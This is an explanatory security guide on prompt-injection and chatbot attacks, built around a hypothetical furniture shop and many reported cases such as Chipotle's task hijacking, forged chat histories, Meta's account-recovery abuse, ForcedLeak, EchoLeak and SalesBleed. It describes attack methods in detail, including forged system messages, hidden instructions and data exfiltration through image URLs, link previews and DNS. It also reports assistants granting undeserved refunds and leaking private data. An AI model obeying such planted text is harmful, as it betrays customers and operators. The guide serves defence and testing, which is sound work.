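The best-known checklist comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August (LLM stands for large language model). SC Media gives the ten entries in order, and most of them have a counterpart at the furniture shop:

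| Rank | OWASP entry | Example at the furniture shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Every row of the shop's ranking |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Customer records leave through the summary page |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The staff-side agent can open every record but needs only the sender's |
| 4 | Supply chain | A software package that the programmers installed contains malicious code |
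| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Mostly the model provider's concern, since the shop trains nothing |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Someone keeps the assistant busy and runs up the bill |
| 7 | Misinformation | The assistant gives a wrong returns policy, with or without an attacker |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | A customer gets the assistant to repeat its system prompt |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Someone words a review so that the document search keeps returning it |
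| 10 | Improper output handling | The staff page loads an image that the summary refers to |

The list is most useful for finding omissions. The shop's ranking has no row for unbounded consumption, because a flood of pointless conversations steals no data and triggers no refund. The programmers could easily miss this threat when they trace data through a diagram.

The order of the entries is less useful to a single organization. According to Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, practitioners' judgement counted for 75% of the ranking and a set of 6,639 real incidents for 25%. Prompt injection ranks first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not be in the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be right,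 but the count would also be low if experts overrate the danger, or if people record a successful injection under the harm it caused, such as leaked data. Misinformation ranked far higher in the incident data than in practitioners' judgement, according to Invicti, a company that sells security testing.

The security firm Citadelo points out that improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth on OWASP's list, the biggest drop of any entry. Yet the furniture shop's most expensive threat depends on it, because customer records leak when the staff page loads an image. If the programmers worked through the list from the top, they would reach that problem last.

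OWASP has a separate list for agents, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduced in December 2025. Its entries are:

- goal hijacking
- tool misuse
- abuse of identity and privileges
- supply chain flaws
- unexpected code execution
- poisoned memory or context
- insecure messages between agents
- cascading failures
- exploitation of people's trust in agents
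- rogue agents

According to Superblocks, OWASP moves a risk to this list once a model gains tools, memory and the power to act on its own. The furniture shop should check both lists, but it can quickly rule out several agent entries because its applications don't run code written by the model or send each other messages.

The entry on people's trust points to a threat missing from the shop's ranking. Refunds above £50 go to staff, who read the agent's summaries. Someone could word an enquiry form so that the summary reports a manager's promise of a £400 refund, and a busy employee might pay it. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name a real incident for six of the ten entries, but not for this one. This kind of attack may be rarer than the others, or just harder to recognise afterwards.

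MITRE ATLAS is closer to a reference work. In it, MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, catalogues attackers' tactics and techniques against AI systems, possible countermeasures and case studies. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the catalogue had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with companies contributed more than 45 further techniques and sub-techniques, and that MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly.

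Two programmers do not need to read all of that and can look up one row of their ranking at a time. Each technique has a maturity level based on the evidence that it works. "Feasible", for example, means that it has worked in a research or academic setting. These levels are a better basis for estimating likelihood than intuition, although a technique's record elsewhere does not show how many people will try it on a furniture shop. The consultancy Thoughtworks values ATLAS mainly as a shared vocabulary, and finds that teams without one overlook risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise.

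None of these lists can replace the map, because one category can include attacks that take very different paths. All five rows of the shop's ranking are prompt injection, but their yearly cost runs from £800 to £12,000. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that injected text may come directly from the user, from a retrieved document, from stored memory or through a tool's output. The shop assistant has no memory between conversations, so the corresponding paths are the chat window, a review and an order record. A developer who filters only the chat window and then marks prompt injection as handled has covered one of the three.

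### Two quick tests of the finished map

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) classes an application as vulnerable to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Data can leave through a request to another server, an image that loads automatically or a link that the user clicks. Willison lists 17 cases, starting in April 2023, in products from companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Slack. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route that let data out.

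Meta's test covers more kinds of harm. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state, meaning alter something outside the conversation, or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Meta intends the rule to hold until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

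Suppose the shop's chat window displays product photos, so that it loads images as the staff page does.

| | Shop assistant | Staff-side agent |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Messages, reviews, delivery notes | Enquiry forms, delivery notes |
| Private data | The current customer's orders | All customer records |
| Way to send data out | Images and links in the chat window | Images and links on the summary page |
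| Power to change something | Refunds | None beyond saving summaries |

Both applications fail both tests. The staff-side agent's failure was expected because the route through its summary page already ranks first. The assistant's failure reveals a new route, in which a planted review could make the assistant put a customer's name and address into an image URL. The reviewer would then receive the details of people who asked about that product. If the programmers guess that this would happen once in ten years and cost £20,000, the route adds an expected £2,000 a year and ranks third.

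If neither page loaded images or showed clickable links, the staff-side agent would pass both tests. The assistant would pass Willison's test but fail Meta's, because it pays refunds. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledged that his trifecta covers only data theft and welcomed Meta's addition of state changes.

Meta's rule doesn't fit the shop assistant well, though. Its examples are mostly agents that act for their user, such as a travel assistant that asks for confirmation before paying a deposit. The shop assistant acts for the shop, and the customer may be the attacker. A customer who is tricking the assistant into a refund will confirm it, so the approval has to come from staff.

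A customer's own orders are also arguably not private from that customer, which leaves only two properties in a direct attack through the chat. Meta originally labelled the combination of untrustworthy input and the power to change state as safe in its diagram. Willison at first praised the rule without objecting to this label, then posted a correction on the forum Hacker News, as simonw, saying that this combination can do harm even without access to private data. The undeserved refunds in the shop's ranking are an example. Meta has since changed the diagram, and describes the rule as a supplement to principles such as least privilege, which means giving a component only the access its task needs.

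An agent that passes both tests can still face other threats. For example, a form that produces a false summary about a promised refund would still work on a staff-side agent that passed, because it doesn't need a way to send data out. Meta states that its rule does not prevent misinformation in an agent's response.

### Common mistakes

Developers often count only the chat window as an entry point, because they expect attacks there. Entry points also multiply after launch. If the shop lets customers send photos of damaged furniture, writing in a photo becomes another way to get text to the model. Invicti describes attacks that hide instructions in images, audio or video as increasingly viable and mostly undefended against.

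Another mistake is to trust documents because they are stored internally. Suppose the shop's staff keep a private help page for the assistant to search and paste customers' emails into it as examples. Strangers have then written part of an internal page. Abi Raghuram demonstrated the danger in September 2025 in Notion, a program for shared notes and documents. As Willison recounts, a user asked Notion's agent to summarize a PDF that looked ordinary but contained white text on a white background. The hidden text led the agent to collect data from a private client list and send it out in a web search.

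Developers also forget what other software does with the model's output. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, could send messages to its own user's inbox without approval. The messages could contain external images, and opening such a message could leak links for downloading the user's files. Output that no person reads needs the same care. If the shop exported its summaries to a spreadsheet as comma-separated text, nccdavid's example of a corrupted format would apply. A comma in the wrong place can push text into the next column, where the spreadsheet might treat it as an order number or an amount to pay.

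## Attacks typed into the chat window

Anyone who visits the furniture shop's website can write to its assistant. Most will ask about deliveries, but a few will try to get free work out of it, read its system prompt, misuse its tools, get a refund they aren't owed, or make it write something vile under the shop's name. These attacks can cost the shop a lot of money or almost none, depending mostly on what the assistant can access.

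### Free work

In March 2026, developers noticed that Pepper, the ordering chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, would answer programming questions and write code. This is *task hijacking*, in which a user gets an application to do work outside its purpose. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that Maksim Soltan worked out how the chat window communicated with Chipotle's server, so that other programs could use the model without paying, and that Rob Dezendorf then connected the model to an open-source coding tool and published the result as ChipotlAI Max. Chipotle changed its product to stop this.

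The story spread through jokes and screenshots, and CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) credits a LinkedIn post by the head of Docket, a company that sells tools for testing such chatbots. The main facts are still solid, because Dezendorf gave Gizmodo an interview and both outlets report Chipotle's repair. The evidence about Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, is weaker. Tom's Hardware, starting from a viral post on X, reported in March that users could get it to go off task, and CX Foundation adds an example from the analyst Ian Jacobs. A screenshot can show that a chatbot gave an answer once, but not how many attempts that took or whether anyone edited the image.

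It is unclear how much Chipotle lost. CX Foundation thinks the company risked spending significant sums on model use, while Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor, told Gizmodo that the activity did not meaningfully affect its costs. A few homework requests among the furniture shop's 20,000 monthly conversations would cost pennies. The shop should worry about programs like Dezendorf's, which can send requests all day and run up a substantial bill.

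The law may not deter people much. Joseph DeMarco, a lawyer who specialises in cybercrime, doubted that ChipotlAI Max broke the American law against computer hacking, because the chatbot was open to the public and nobody guessed a password. Lev-Aritz thought Chipotle could claim a breach of its terms of use, but would struggle to quantify the damage. She saw more legal risk in Dezendorf's published instructions for doing the same to other companies' chatbots, including Home Depot's and Expedia's.

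### Forged conversations

Individual cases don't show how common such weaknesses are. Kaya and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined 17 chatbot plugins, which are ready-made chatbots that a site owner installs and connects to a rented model. Seven were for WordPress, the most popular software for building websites, and ten worked on any site. The researchers left out the more expensive services that large companies use, such as Zendesk, so their results mostly apply to small organisations.

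The researchers searched the August 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for the traces that each plugin leaves in a page's code. They found one of the plugins on 10,417 of 38.3 million domains. They visited a random sample of 200 of these and found a working chatbot on 125. Some of the others had run out of OpenAI credit. If that sample is representative, about 6,500 of the 10,417 sites had a chatbot that someone could attack. The same search of the April 2025 archive found 17,474 sites with one of the plugins.

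Eight of the plugins, used on about 8,000 of the sites, stored the conversation in the visitor's browser, which sent the history back with every new message. The server did not check the history for changes, so a visitor could rewrite the chatbot's earlier replies to make it seem to have already agreed to something. With seven of the eight plugins, the visitor could also add messages in the *system* role, which models are trained to obey over user messages.

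The provider's role markers gave no protection here, because the plugin passed on whatever role the browser sent and the provider's software marked the message with that role. The site owner was unlikely to notice, since none of the eight plugins showed the forged messages in its dashboard.

Large companies make similar mistakes. In 2025 Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners examined the chatbot on the website of the train operator Eurostar. Willing (2025) explains in *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* that a filter checked each message and signed the ones it approved, but the server verified only the newest signature. Donald could alter earlier messages in his browser, send a harmless new one, and have the model read text that the filter had never checked. He used this to extract the model's name and its system prompt.

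### Reading the system prompt

Kaya and colleagues also tried to extract system prompts from live chatbots on 300 randomly chosen sites that used the most popular plugin. When they simply asked, 1% of the chatbots revealed their prompts. A forged system message worked on 56%, and a forged earlier reply worked on 55%. Together the two methods extracted 219 prompts, or 73%.

The researchers had no original prompts to compare these with, so they counted a leak when the answer contained at least three sentences that looked like a developer's instructions. A model could have invented such text, but 76% of the prompts closely matched one of the plugin maker's published templates and 31% were exact copies, which a model is unlikely to produce by guessing.

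Those matches also show that most leaks revealed little. A typical owner had added a chatbot name, a postal address or a note on tone to a public template. A leak matters if the prompt contains something confidential, such as a password or an unannounced discount, or if it helps someone plan another attack. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated attacker that studies a company's policy before contacting its support agent, then leaves out any detail that would lead the agent to refuse. For example, if the policy does not allow cancellations for a change of plans, the attacker never mentions one. A customer who has read the shop's unpublished rules on damage claims could do the same.

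Security specialists disagree about whether a leak like Eurostar's counts as a vulnerability. A critic at mldangelo.pages.dev argues that Donald demonstrated no access to other people's data and no unauthorised action, only what could happen if the chatbot had more powers. City AM's *Eurostar's new AI chatbot left customers exposed* reports that customers' personal information sat behind a login. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025) reports that Pen Test Partners accepted that the harm was limited, but warned that it would grow if Eurostar let the chatbot handle bookings or accounts. The critic is right about the chatbot as it stood. A developer who plans to add tools should fix the history check first, because the flaw would otherwise let strangers influence those tools.

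Donald also got the chatbot to return web-page code, which the chat window ran instead of displaying as text. In his test this affected only his own browser, but such a flaw can do more damage when the code reaches someone else. OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025) describes how researchers combined a prompt attack on Lenovo's support chatbot, Lena, with a similar flaw. An attacker could have stolen session cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in, and possibly reached company systems. Lenovo has fixed the flaw. If the furniture shop's staff read chat transcripts in a browser, the page should show them as plain text.

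### Why strict instructions protected the task but not the tools

Nearly all the prompts that Kaya and colleagues extracted included an instruction to refuse off-topic questions. To measure how well such instructions work, they built their own version of a typical plugin and set it up as a sales assistant for a maker of reusable water bottles. They tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with three system prompts. The *loose* prompt only described the sales role. The *hardened* prompt also forbade tasks unrelated to that role, and the *specific* prompt banned programming by name as well. The loose and hardened prompts came from templates that were each used by a third of the live sites.

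In the task-hijacking test, the attacker tried to get the chatbot to write a short computer program. In the tool-hijacking test, the attacker tried to misuse a tool that notified staff on Slack when a customer mentioned certain topics. This attack counted as successful if the chatbot posted a suspicious link to a channel that the whole company could read. The researchers ran every combination ten times per model, and the table gives the average success rates.

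| Attack and how it arrived | Loose prompt | Hardened prompt | Specific prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, typed by the user | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Programming, forged earlier reply | 59% | 38% | 15% |
| Programming, forged system message | 98% | 62% | 24% |
| Tool misuse, typed by the user | 37% | 38% | 37% |
| Tool misuse, forged earlier reply | 48% | 67% | 71% |
| Tool misuse, forged system message | 30% | 40% | 60% |

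The figures for forged system messages cover only the five OpenAI models, because the other providers accept a single system message.

Kaya and colleagues report that attacks in the programming tests succeeded in 25 to 100% of cases when a plugin mixed up the roles, and in 0 to 25% when it kept them apart. They estimate that forging the history makes attacks three to eight times as likely to succeed. None of the 220 typed requests for a program succeeded against the hardened prompts. But these tests used one fixed wording, whereas a determined attacker would adjust it after a refusal.

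Stricter prompts did nothing to stop typed attacks on the tool, probably because using the tool was part of the assistant's job. A rule against unrelated tasks gives a model grounds to refuse to write a program, but it doesn't cover sending a notification that the developer wanted sent. The attacker changed only the notification's channel and contents. The researchers conclude that protecting the system prompt and protecting the tool instructions are largely separate problems.

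In one test, a language model rewrote the tool's instructions. The new version told the chatbot to ignore any message that tried to change how it used the tool, and to use only the channel and topics the developer had set. Attack success fell by 40 to 75%, a useful gain for little work, but many attacks still succeeded. If the developer writes the channel's name into the tool's code, the chatbot can't choose the channel at all.

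Typed attacks on the tool worked every time on all three Google models and on Anthropic's small Claude 3.5 Haiku, but almost never on OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models resisted the programming request better than OpenAI's when it came in a forged reply and the prompt was loose. All of these models have since been superseded, so the ranking is out of date, but the differences suggest that a shop should repeat its tests when it switches models.

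### False details in a tool call

The most serious real case of tool misuse so far involved an AI support assistant that Meta introduced in March 2026 to help people recover their accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that at the end of May, instructions began to circulate on Telegram for getting the assistant to add a new email address to somebody else's Instagram account and then reset the password. Attackers took over the accounts of the Obama White House and the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force and used them to post pro-Iranian messages.

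The takeovers are well documented, and Meta acknowledged the problem. The exact method is less certain because it is known mainly from a video the attackers released. There is also some doubt about whether Meta's fix worked. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that a Meta spokesman said on a Monday that the issue was already fixed, but that the next day more users reported losing their accounts and members of the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked.

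An attack like this needs no clever wording, because the assistant's job was to change contact details for people who had lost access, and a thief's request looks the same as an honest customer's. The system has to verify who is asking, and a language model can't do that reliably by reading a chat.

Simulations point to the same weakness. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play customers who try to talk a retailer's support agent into breaking its rules. In one scenario, the customer wants a new recovery email address and a password reset. As the support agent, Claude Opus 4.8 failed in all five of its completed conversations, and Gemini 3.5 Flash failed in all seven of its completed conversations.

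The furniture shop's equivalent is an order number. If the order lookup accepts any number, a customer can ask about a neighbour's order and read the name, address and contents. False details do no harm when the tool can return only public information. Kaya and colleagues left one popular booking tool out of their tests because it only showed links to public calendars.

### Promises, discounts and refunds

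In December 2023 Chris Bakke, a former employee of X, got a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to agree to sell him a new Tahoe, a large SUV, for $1. He posted the exchange, and it became the standard example of a chatbot agreeing to terms its operator would not accept. The dealership did not honour the deal, and the only known harm was some embarrassment. Bakke's own post is the main evidence for the conversation.

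A promise like this costs the business little when the chatbot can't carry it out. A customer who coaxed a chatbot into offering a car for $1 can hardly claim to have trusted the offer, unlike the passenger in the Air Canada case. A smaller promise is riskier. An employee who finds a 15% discount in a chat transcript may apply it because it looks like one a colleague could have offered.

An attack causes an immediate loss if the chatbot can pay out money. There are few well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 of customers talking a shop's chatbot into a discount or refund, perhaps because shops have no reason to publish them and customers who succeed have good reason to keep quiet. Simulations are therefore the best available evidence.

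Hashemi Rad and colleagues built an imaginary retailer with a written policy, a customer database and 33 tools. They wrote 17 scenarios in which a customer wants something the policy forbids, such as a return after the deadline or a replacement for damaged furniture without sending the original back. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played the customer and could not see the policy or the tools. In one scenario, the customer is returning a speaker that a friend gave her and asks for the refund as a gift card sent to a new email address, so that the friend won't find out. When the agent refuses, she stays polite, suggests that her account record is out of date, mentions an earlier employee's approval, and asks for a manager.

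Across 153 such conversations per model, the failure rate ranged from 28% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 48% for Mistral Large 3. When the simulated customer had the same goal but no prepared tactics, the rate ranged from 12% to 29%. These rates somewhat overstate how often the fraud succeeded, because at the end of some conversations the customer gives up and asks for something the policy allows, and an agent that doesn't provide it also fails. But in nine of the 17 scenarios, refusing is enough to pass, so a failure there means the agent did something it shouldn't have.

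Hashemi Rad and colleagues found that the average failure rate rose from 39% to 56% when the simulated customer finished an unrelated, legitimate task before starting the attack. They think the completed task builds trust. Longer conversations alone did not have this effect in the two models they checked. Sending the agent the policy again before the attack did not reduce the effect. This matters for the furniture shop, where a customer asking for an undeserved refund may well have asked a genuine question about delivery first.

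The shop's ranking of threats assumed that one attempt in twenty wins an undeserved refund. At 100 attempts a month, the yearly loss from refunds would match the £12,000 expected from the enquiry form if one in five succeeded:

1,200 attempts × 1/5 × £50 = £12,000

The average failure rate for simulated customers without prepared tactics was also about one in five. The comparison is rough because real customers differ from a language model playing one, and the shop's refund code may block some of what the assistant agrees to. Even so, the programmers should measure their own rate rather than rely on the guess.

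### Offensive or dangerous answers

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the delivery company DPD, could not get its chatbot to connect him to a person. He asked it to swear and to write a poem about how bad DPD was, and it did both. His screenshots went viral. Many such stories are unconfirmed, but DPD confirmed this one, blamed a faulty system update and fixed the problem.

When DPD's chatbot swore, it probably broke DPD's rules but not the model provider's. A jailbreak can draw out worse material, such as instructions for committing a crime. The shop gains nothing by being strict about this with an adult who reads the text privately and could get it elsewhere. The harm comes when the user is a child or publishes the text with the shop's logo on it. The provider may also hold the shop responsible for users' requests, because they come through the shop's account.

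The provider's training stops many jailbreaks, but a shop that runs a small model on its own computers has less of this protection, and nobody monitors or repairs the model centrally after the shop downloads it. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) tried 73 jailbreaks and 94 prompt injections on ten open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, the sizes that universities and small companies can run themselves. Five simple filters that need no retraining stopped straightforward attacks, but long prompts that wrapped the request in a chain of reasoning consistently got through.

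### Plugins that read customer reviews

Kaya and colleagues found another weakness in the same plugins that attackers can exploit without using the chat window. Fifteen of the 17 can automatically copy a website's text for the chatbot to use in its answers. The copying tools took all the visible text on a page, without separating the shop's descriptions from its customers' reviews.

The researchers estimated how often this already happened on real sites, without planting anything themselves. They randomly picked 100 online shops that had working chatbots from the most popular plugin. Of these, 36 displayed customer reviews on their product pages. The researchers asked those 36 chatbots about complaints in the reviews, and 13 answered with specific details. From this, the study estimates that about 13% of e-commerce sites expose their chatbots to outsiders' text. With a sample of 100, the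 true share for this plugin could plausibly lie between 8% and 21%. It may be higher still, because some chatbots refused to discuss customers and the researchers asked each one at most five questions.

In the water-bottle simulation, a rival firm posts a review with a hidden purpose, and an honest customer later asks about the product. The attack succeeds if the chatbot searches the web for the rival's brand and gives the customer links to it. When the plugin labelled the retrieved text as a tool's output, the role that models trust least, the attack worked 6 to 13% of the time, depending on the system prompt. The success rate rose to 32 to 41% when the plugin instead appended the text to the system prompt.

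Some newer and larger models did worst in the second arrangement. OpenAI's o4-mini followed the planted review in nearly every run, while the smaller GPT-4o mini never did. Kaya and colleagues attribute this to stronger models being better at following instructions in the system prompt. Seven of the plugins, including the two most popular, inserted retrieved text in the system role. A site owner could have discovered this only by examining the requests the plugin sent to the provider.

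The researchers also built a program that finds customers' text on a web page so the owner can leave it out. On ten real shops it found all of this text, with one false alarm, at about $0.05 per page. The furniture shop could get the same result for free because its own programmers know where the reviews are.

### What the plugin makers did

In October 2024 Kaya and colleagues told the makers of all eight plugins about the forged histories. Four replied within three days. By December the maker of the most popular plugin had moved the history to its own server and tightened its standard prompts, which now forbid programming. That plugin accounted for about half of the 8,000 affected sites.

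The maker of the second most popular plugin, used on 2,400 of the sites, acknowledged the flaw but said that "some plugin workflows rely on the ability to modify messages". It left the flaw in place and added a warning to its logs. The other makers either did not reply or had not acted by the time of the study. The researchers also reported the problem with reviews to the makers of the two most popular plugins, and neither acted.

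The two most popular WordPress plugins had each accumulated more than ten published ordinary web vulnerabilities, so security researchers were clearly looking at them, but for nearly two years nobody reported that a visitor could rewrite the conversation. A shop that rents its chatbot should ask the supplier where the conversation history is stored, and test whether the answer is correct.

### Checks for the shop assistant

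The furniture shop's server should store each conversation and accept only the newest message from the browser. It should also check that the conversation belongs to the visitor who is adding to it. The programmers can test this by using the browser's developer tools to change one of the assistant's earlier replies in an outgoing request and seeing whether the next answer reflects the change. If the history has to stay in the browser, the server should sign every message with a secret key and verify every signature, including those on old messages.

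The shop's code should identify the customer from the website's login, not from anything in the chat. The model may pass an order number to the lookup or refund tool, but the tool should then check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer. The programmers should test this check by calling the tool's code directly with another test customer's order number, because the model may refuse the same request in the chat and so hide a missing check. If the shop lets the assistant change an email address, the shop's code should first send a confirmation request to the address already on file.

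Finally, the programmers should read the system prompt as if the shop were about to publish it, and remove any passwords, API keys, unannounced discounts and private rules for spotting false damage claims. They can leave in the £50 refund limit so the assistant can explain it to customers, provided the refund tool also enforces it.

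## Attacks hidden in content the application reads

Those checks deal with people who type into the chat window. An attacker can also avoid the chat and write something that the application will read later. At the furniture shop, the most serious place for this is the enquiry form, which already ranks first among its threats.

### From planted text to stolen data

An indirect prompt injection usually takes four steps:

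1. The attacker puts text where the application will read it, such as a web form, an email or a web page.
2. Somebody makes an ordinary request, and the application fetches the text into the context to answer it.
3. The model treats part of the text as an instruction and acts on it, using whatever access the application has.
4. The result leaves by a channel that the attacker can watch.

The victim is often the person who makes the request, and they do nothing unusual. For example, an employee asks for a summary of the day's enquiries and gets one. Security companies call an attack *zero-click* if it requires nothing from the victim beyond this kind of ordinary use. The attacker doesn't need an account on the system, because the agent is already logged in.

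Some attacks work without a separate way to send data to the attacker. A chair maker who plants a flattering review only wants the assistant to give a different answer. If planted text leads the assistant to issue refunds, the refund tool sends out the money.

Planted text may also make an application fetch further instructions from the attacker. In January 2026 the security company Varonis published an attack of this kind, called Reprompt, on the consumer version of Microsoft Copilot. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. The victim clicked a genuine Microsoft link that had a prompt written into its address. Copilot then fetched more instructions from the attacker's server, which could choose each one based on the previous answer (The Hacker News, *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot*, 2026). Because the link didn't contain these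 later instructions, an investigator would need a record of the agent's requests to find out what data was taken.

### How the data gets out

When a program requests a web address, the server receives any text added to the end of it, so an attacker only has to get some program to request an address containing the stolen data. An image on the shop's staff page could leak a customer's details this way.

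| Channel | What sends the data | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Link in the answer | The reader's browser | Click it |
| Image in the answer | The reader's browser | Open the page |
| Link preview | A messaging app | Nothing |
| Web page that the agent visits | The computer that runs the agent | Nothing |
| Email, message or file that a tool creates | The mail or file service | Nothing, unless the tool waits for approval |

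Link previews are an easily overlooked way for data to leak. Messaging apps such as Telegram and Discord fetch a linked page to show a small picture or extract. In February 2026 the security company PromptArmor found that this could leak data from OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and can message through such apps. According to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw AI Agent Flaws Could Enable Prompt Injection and Data Exfiltration* (2026), planted text could get the agent to put private data into a web address in its reply, and the app requested that address as soon as the reply appeared. A developer who has prevented this leak on a web page could reintroduce it by letting the same agent post to a staff chat channel.

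A request can also come from a server that the victim's company cannot monitor. ShadowLeak was an attack on users who had connected Gmail to Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that reads many sources on a user's behalf. A crafted email contained invisible instructions to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. The visit came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might show no sign of it, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August.

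A later variant, ZombieAgent, leaked data one character at a time. According to The Hacker News, the attacker supplied a list of ready-made addresses, one for each letter and digit, and the agent spelled out the data by opening them in order. A filter that looks for customers' names in outgoing addresses would miss this, because no single address contains a name.

### Three attacks on Salesforce's forms

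Salesforce sells software for storing customer records, and its Agentforce platform lets companies build AI agents that work on those records. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature lets a company put an enquiry form on its public website and store each submission as a *lead*, the record of a possible customer. The furniture shop has a smaller version of this setup.

Researchers had attacked Salesforce's AI through public forms before the best-known case. In August 2025 Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity announced that his team had taken over Einstein, Salesforce's AI assistant, by registering for more information on a customer's website. He said the team had then rerouted the customer's conversations through its own servers. Salesforce had blocked this attack on 11 July, according to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*.

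Seventeen days later Noma Security reported ForcedLeak, the attack that used an image address to leak the details of sales contacts. The form's description field accepts up to 42,000 characters, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. That gave an attacker plenty of room to hide instructions, which had no effect until an employee asked the agent about the lead.

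Salesforce already had a defence against leaks through images, called a *content security policy*. This is a list that a website sends to the browser, naming the places from which it may load images and other material. One domain on Salesforce's list had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5, according to The Hacker News (2025). The buyer would then receive the image addresses containing the stolen data.

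Salesforce took back the domain. From 8 September 2025, 42 days after Noma's report, it also required an administrator to approve any outside address before an Agentforce or Einstein agent could produce or call it. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* warned that links to feedback forms or outside documentation would stop working until administrators added them to the list. In its web app, Salesforce replaces any unapproved address in an agent's answer with a placeholder before the answer appears. The new rule therefore also removes links that an employee might click, whereas the old list restricted only what the browser loaded by itself.

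An allow-list protects less well if it includes sites where anyone can publish. Salesforce's instructions, *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, use docs.google.com, where anyone can publish a document, as their example of an address to approve. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* advises against patterns that let in sites hosting strangers' content, and suggests blocking images even from approved sites unless the agent needs them. TechNadu points out that an approval applies to the company's whole Salesforce system, so an address added for one agent is also open to everything else in it.

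In June 2026 Zenity reported a way around the list, which it called SalesBleed. The attack began with the same kind of form, and the agent again treated part of a stored record as an instruction, but this time the data left through the domain name system (DNS). Before a computer contacts a website, it uses DNS to translate the site's name into a numerical address, and the request normally reaches a server chosen by the name's owner. If the name contains stolen text, the owner can read it there even if no page loads. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* reports that this evaded the software meant to remove unapproved addresses. Salesforce fixed the bypass on 18 August, and Zenity published its findings on 24 September.

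Zenity's demonstration extracted company names and deal sizes, but the researchers noted that it could have requested anything the agent's record-search tool could reach, which typically includes accounts and contacts. Salesforce's two repairs made it harder for data to leave, but the agent still read strangers' text with the same access as before. After ForcedLeak, Salesforce told Infosecurity Magazine that prompt injection "remains a complex and evolving area". Nine months later, other researchers had found another way to get data out.

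Criminals are not known to have used any of these flaws, though they did want the data. In mid-September 2025 the FBI issued an alert about two groups that had breached Salesforce accounts at several companies. The stolen Drift tokens gave attackers a more direct way in than a planted instruction.

### EchoLeak and its successors

EchoLeak was a similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from an employee's emails and documents. Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, published it on 11 June 2025. The attacker sent the employee an email. When Copilot later retrieved that email to answer a question, the email caused it to collect confidential material and put it in an image address. Zenity explains that the address went through a trusted Microsoft domain, so the browser's restrictions allowed it and the employee's software sent the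 data without a click. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database scored it at 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no attacks on customers that had used it.

On 3 December 2026 the same team, now part of Cato Networks, published three more ways to get data out of Copilot by email, under the name ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes them:

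- Copilot put data into an image address, and Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched the image.
- Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing such an address, and a Microsoft service that processes files in the background visited it.
- Copilot ran program code in a sandbox that should have had no access to the internet, and the code found a way out.

Microsoft now restricts where a browser may load Copilot's images from, but TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that these restrictions apply only to the browser. In the first two attacks, another Microsoft service made the request. Microsoft patched the three flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. The article reports that researchers found no evidence of real attacks, although its headline refers to hackers and a campaign.

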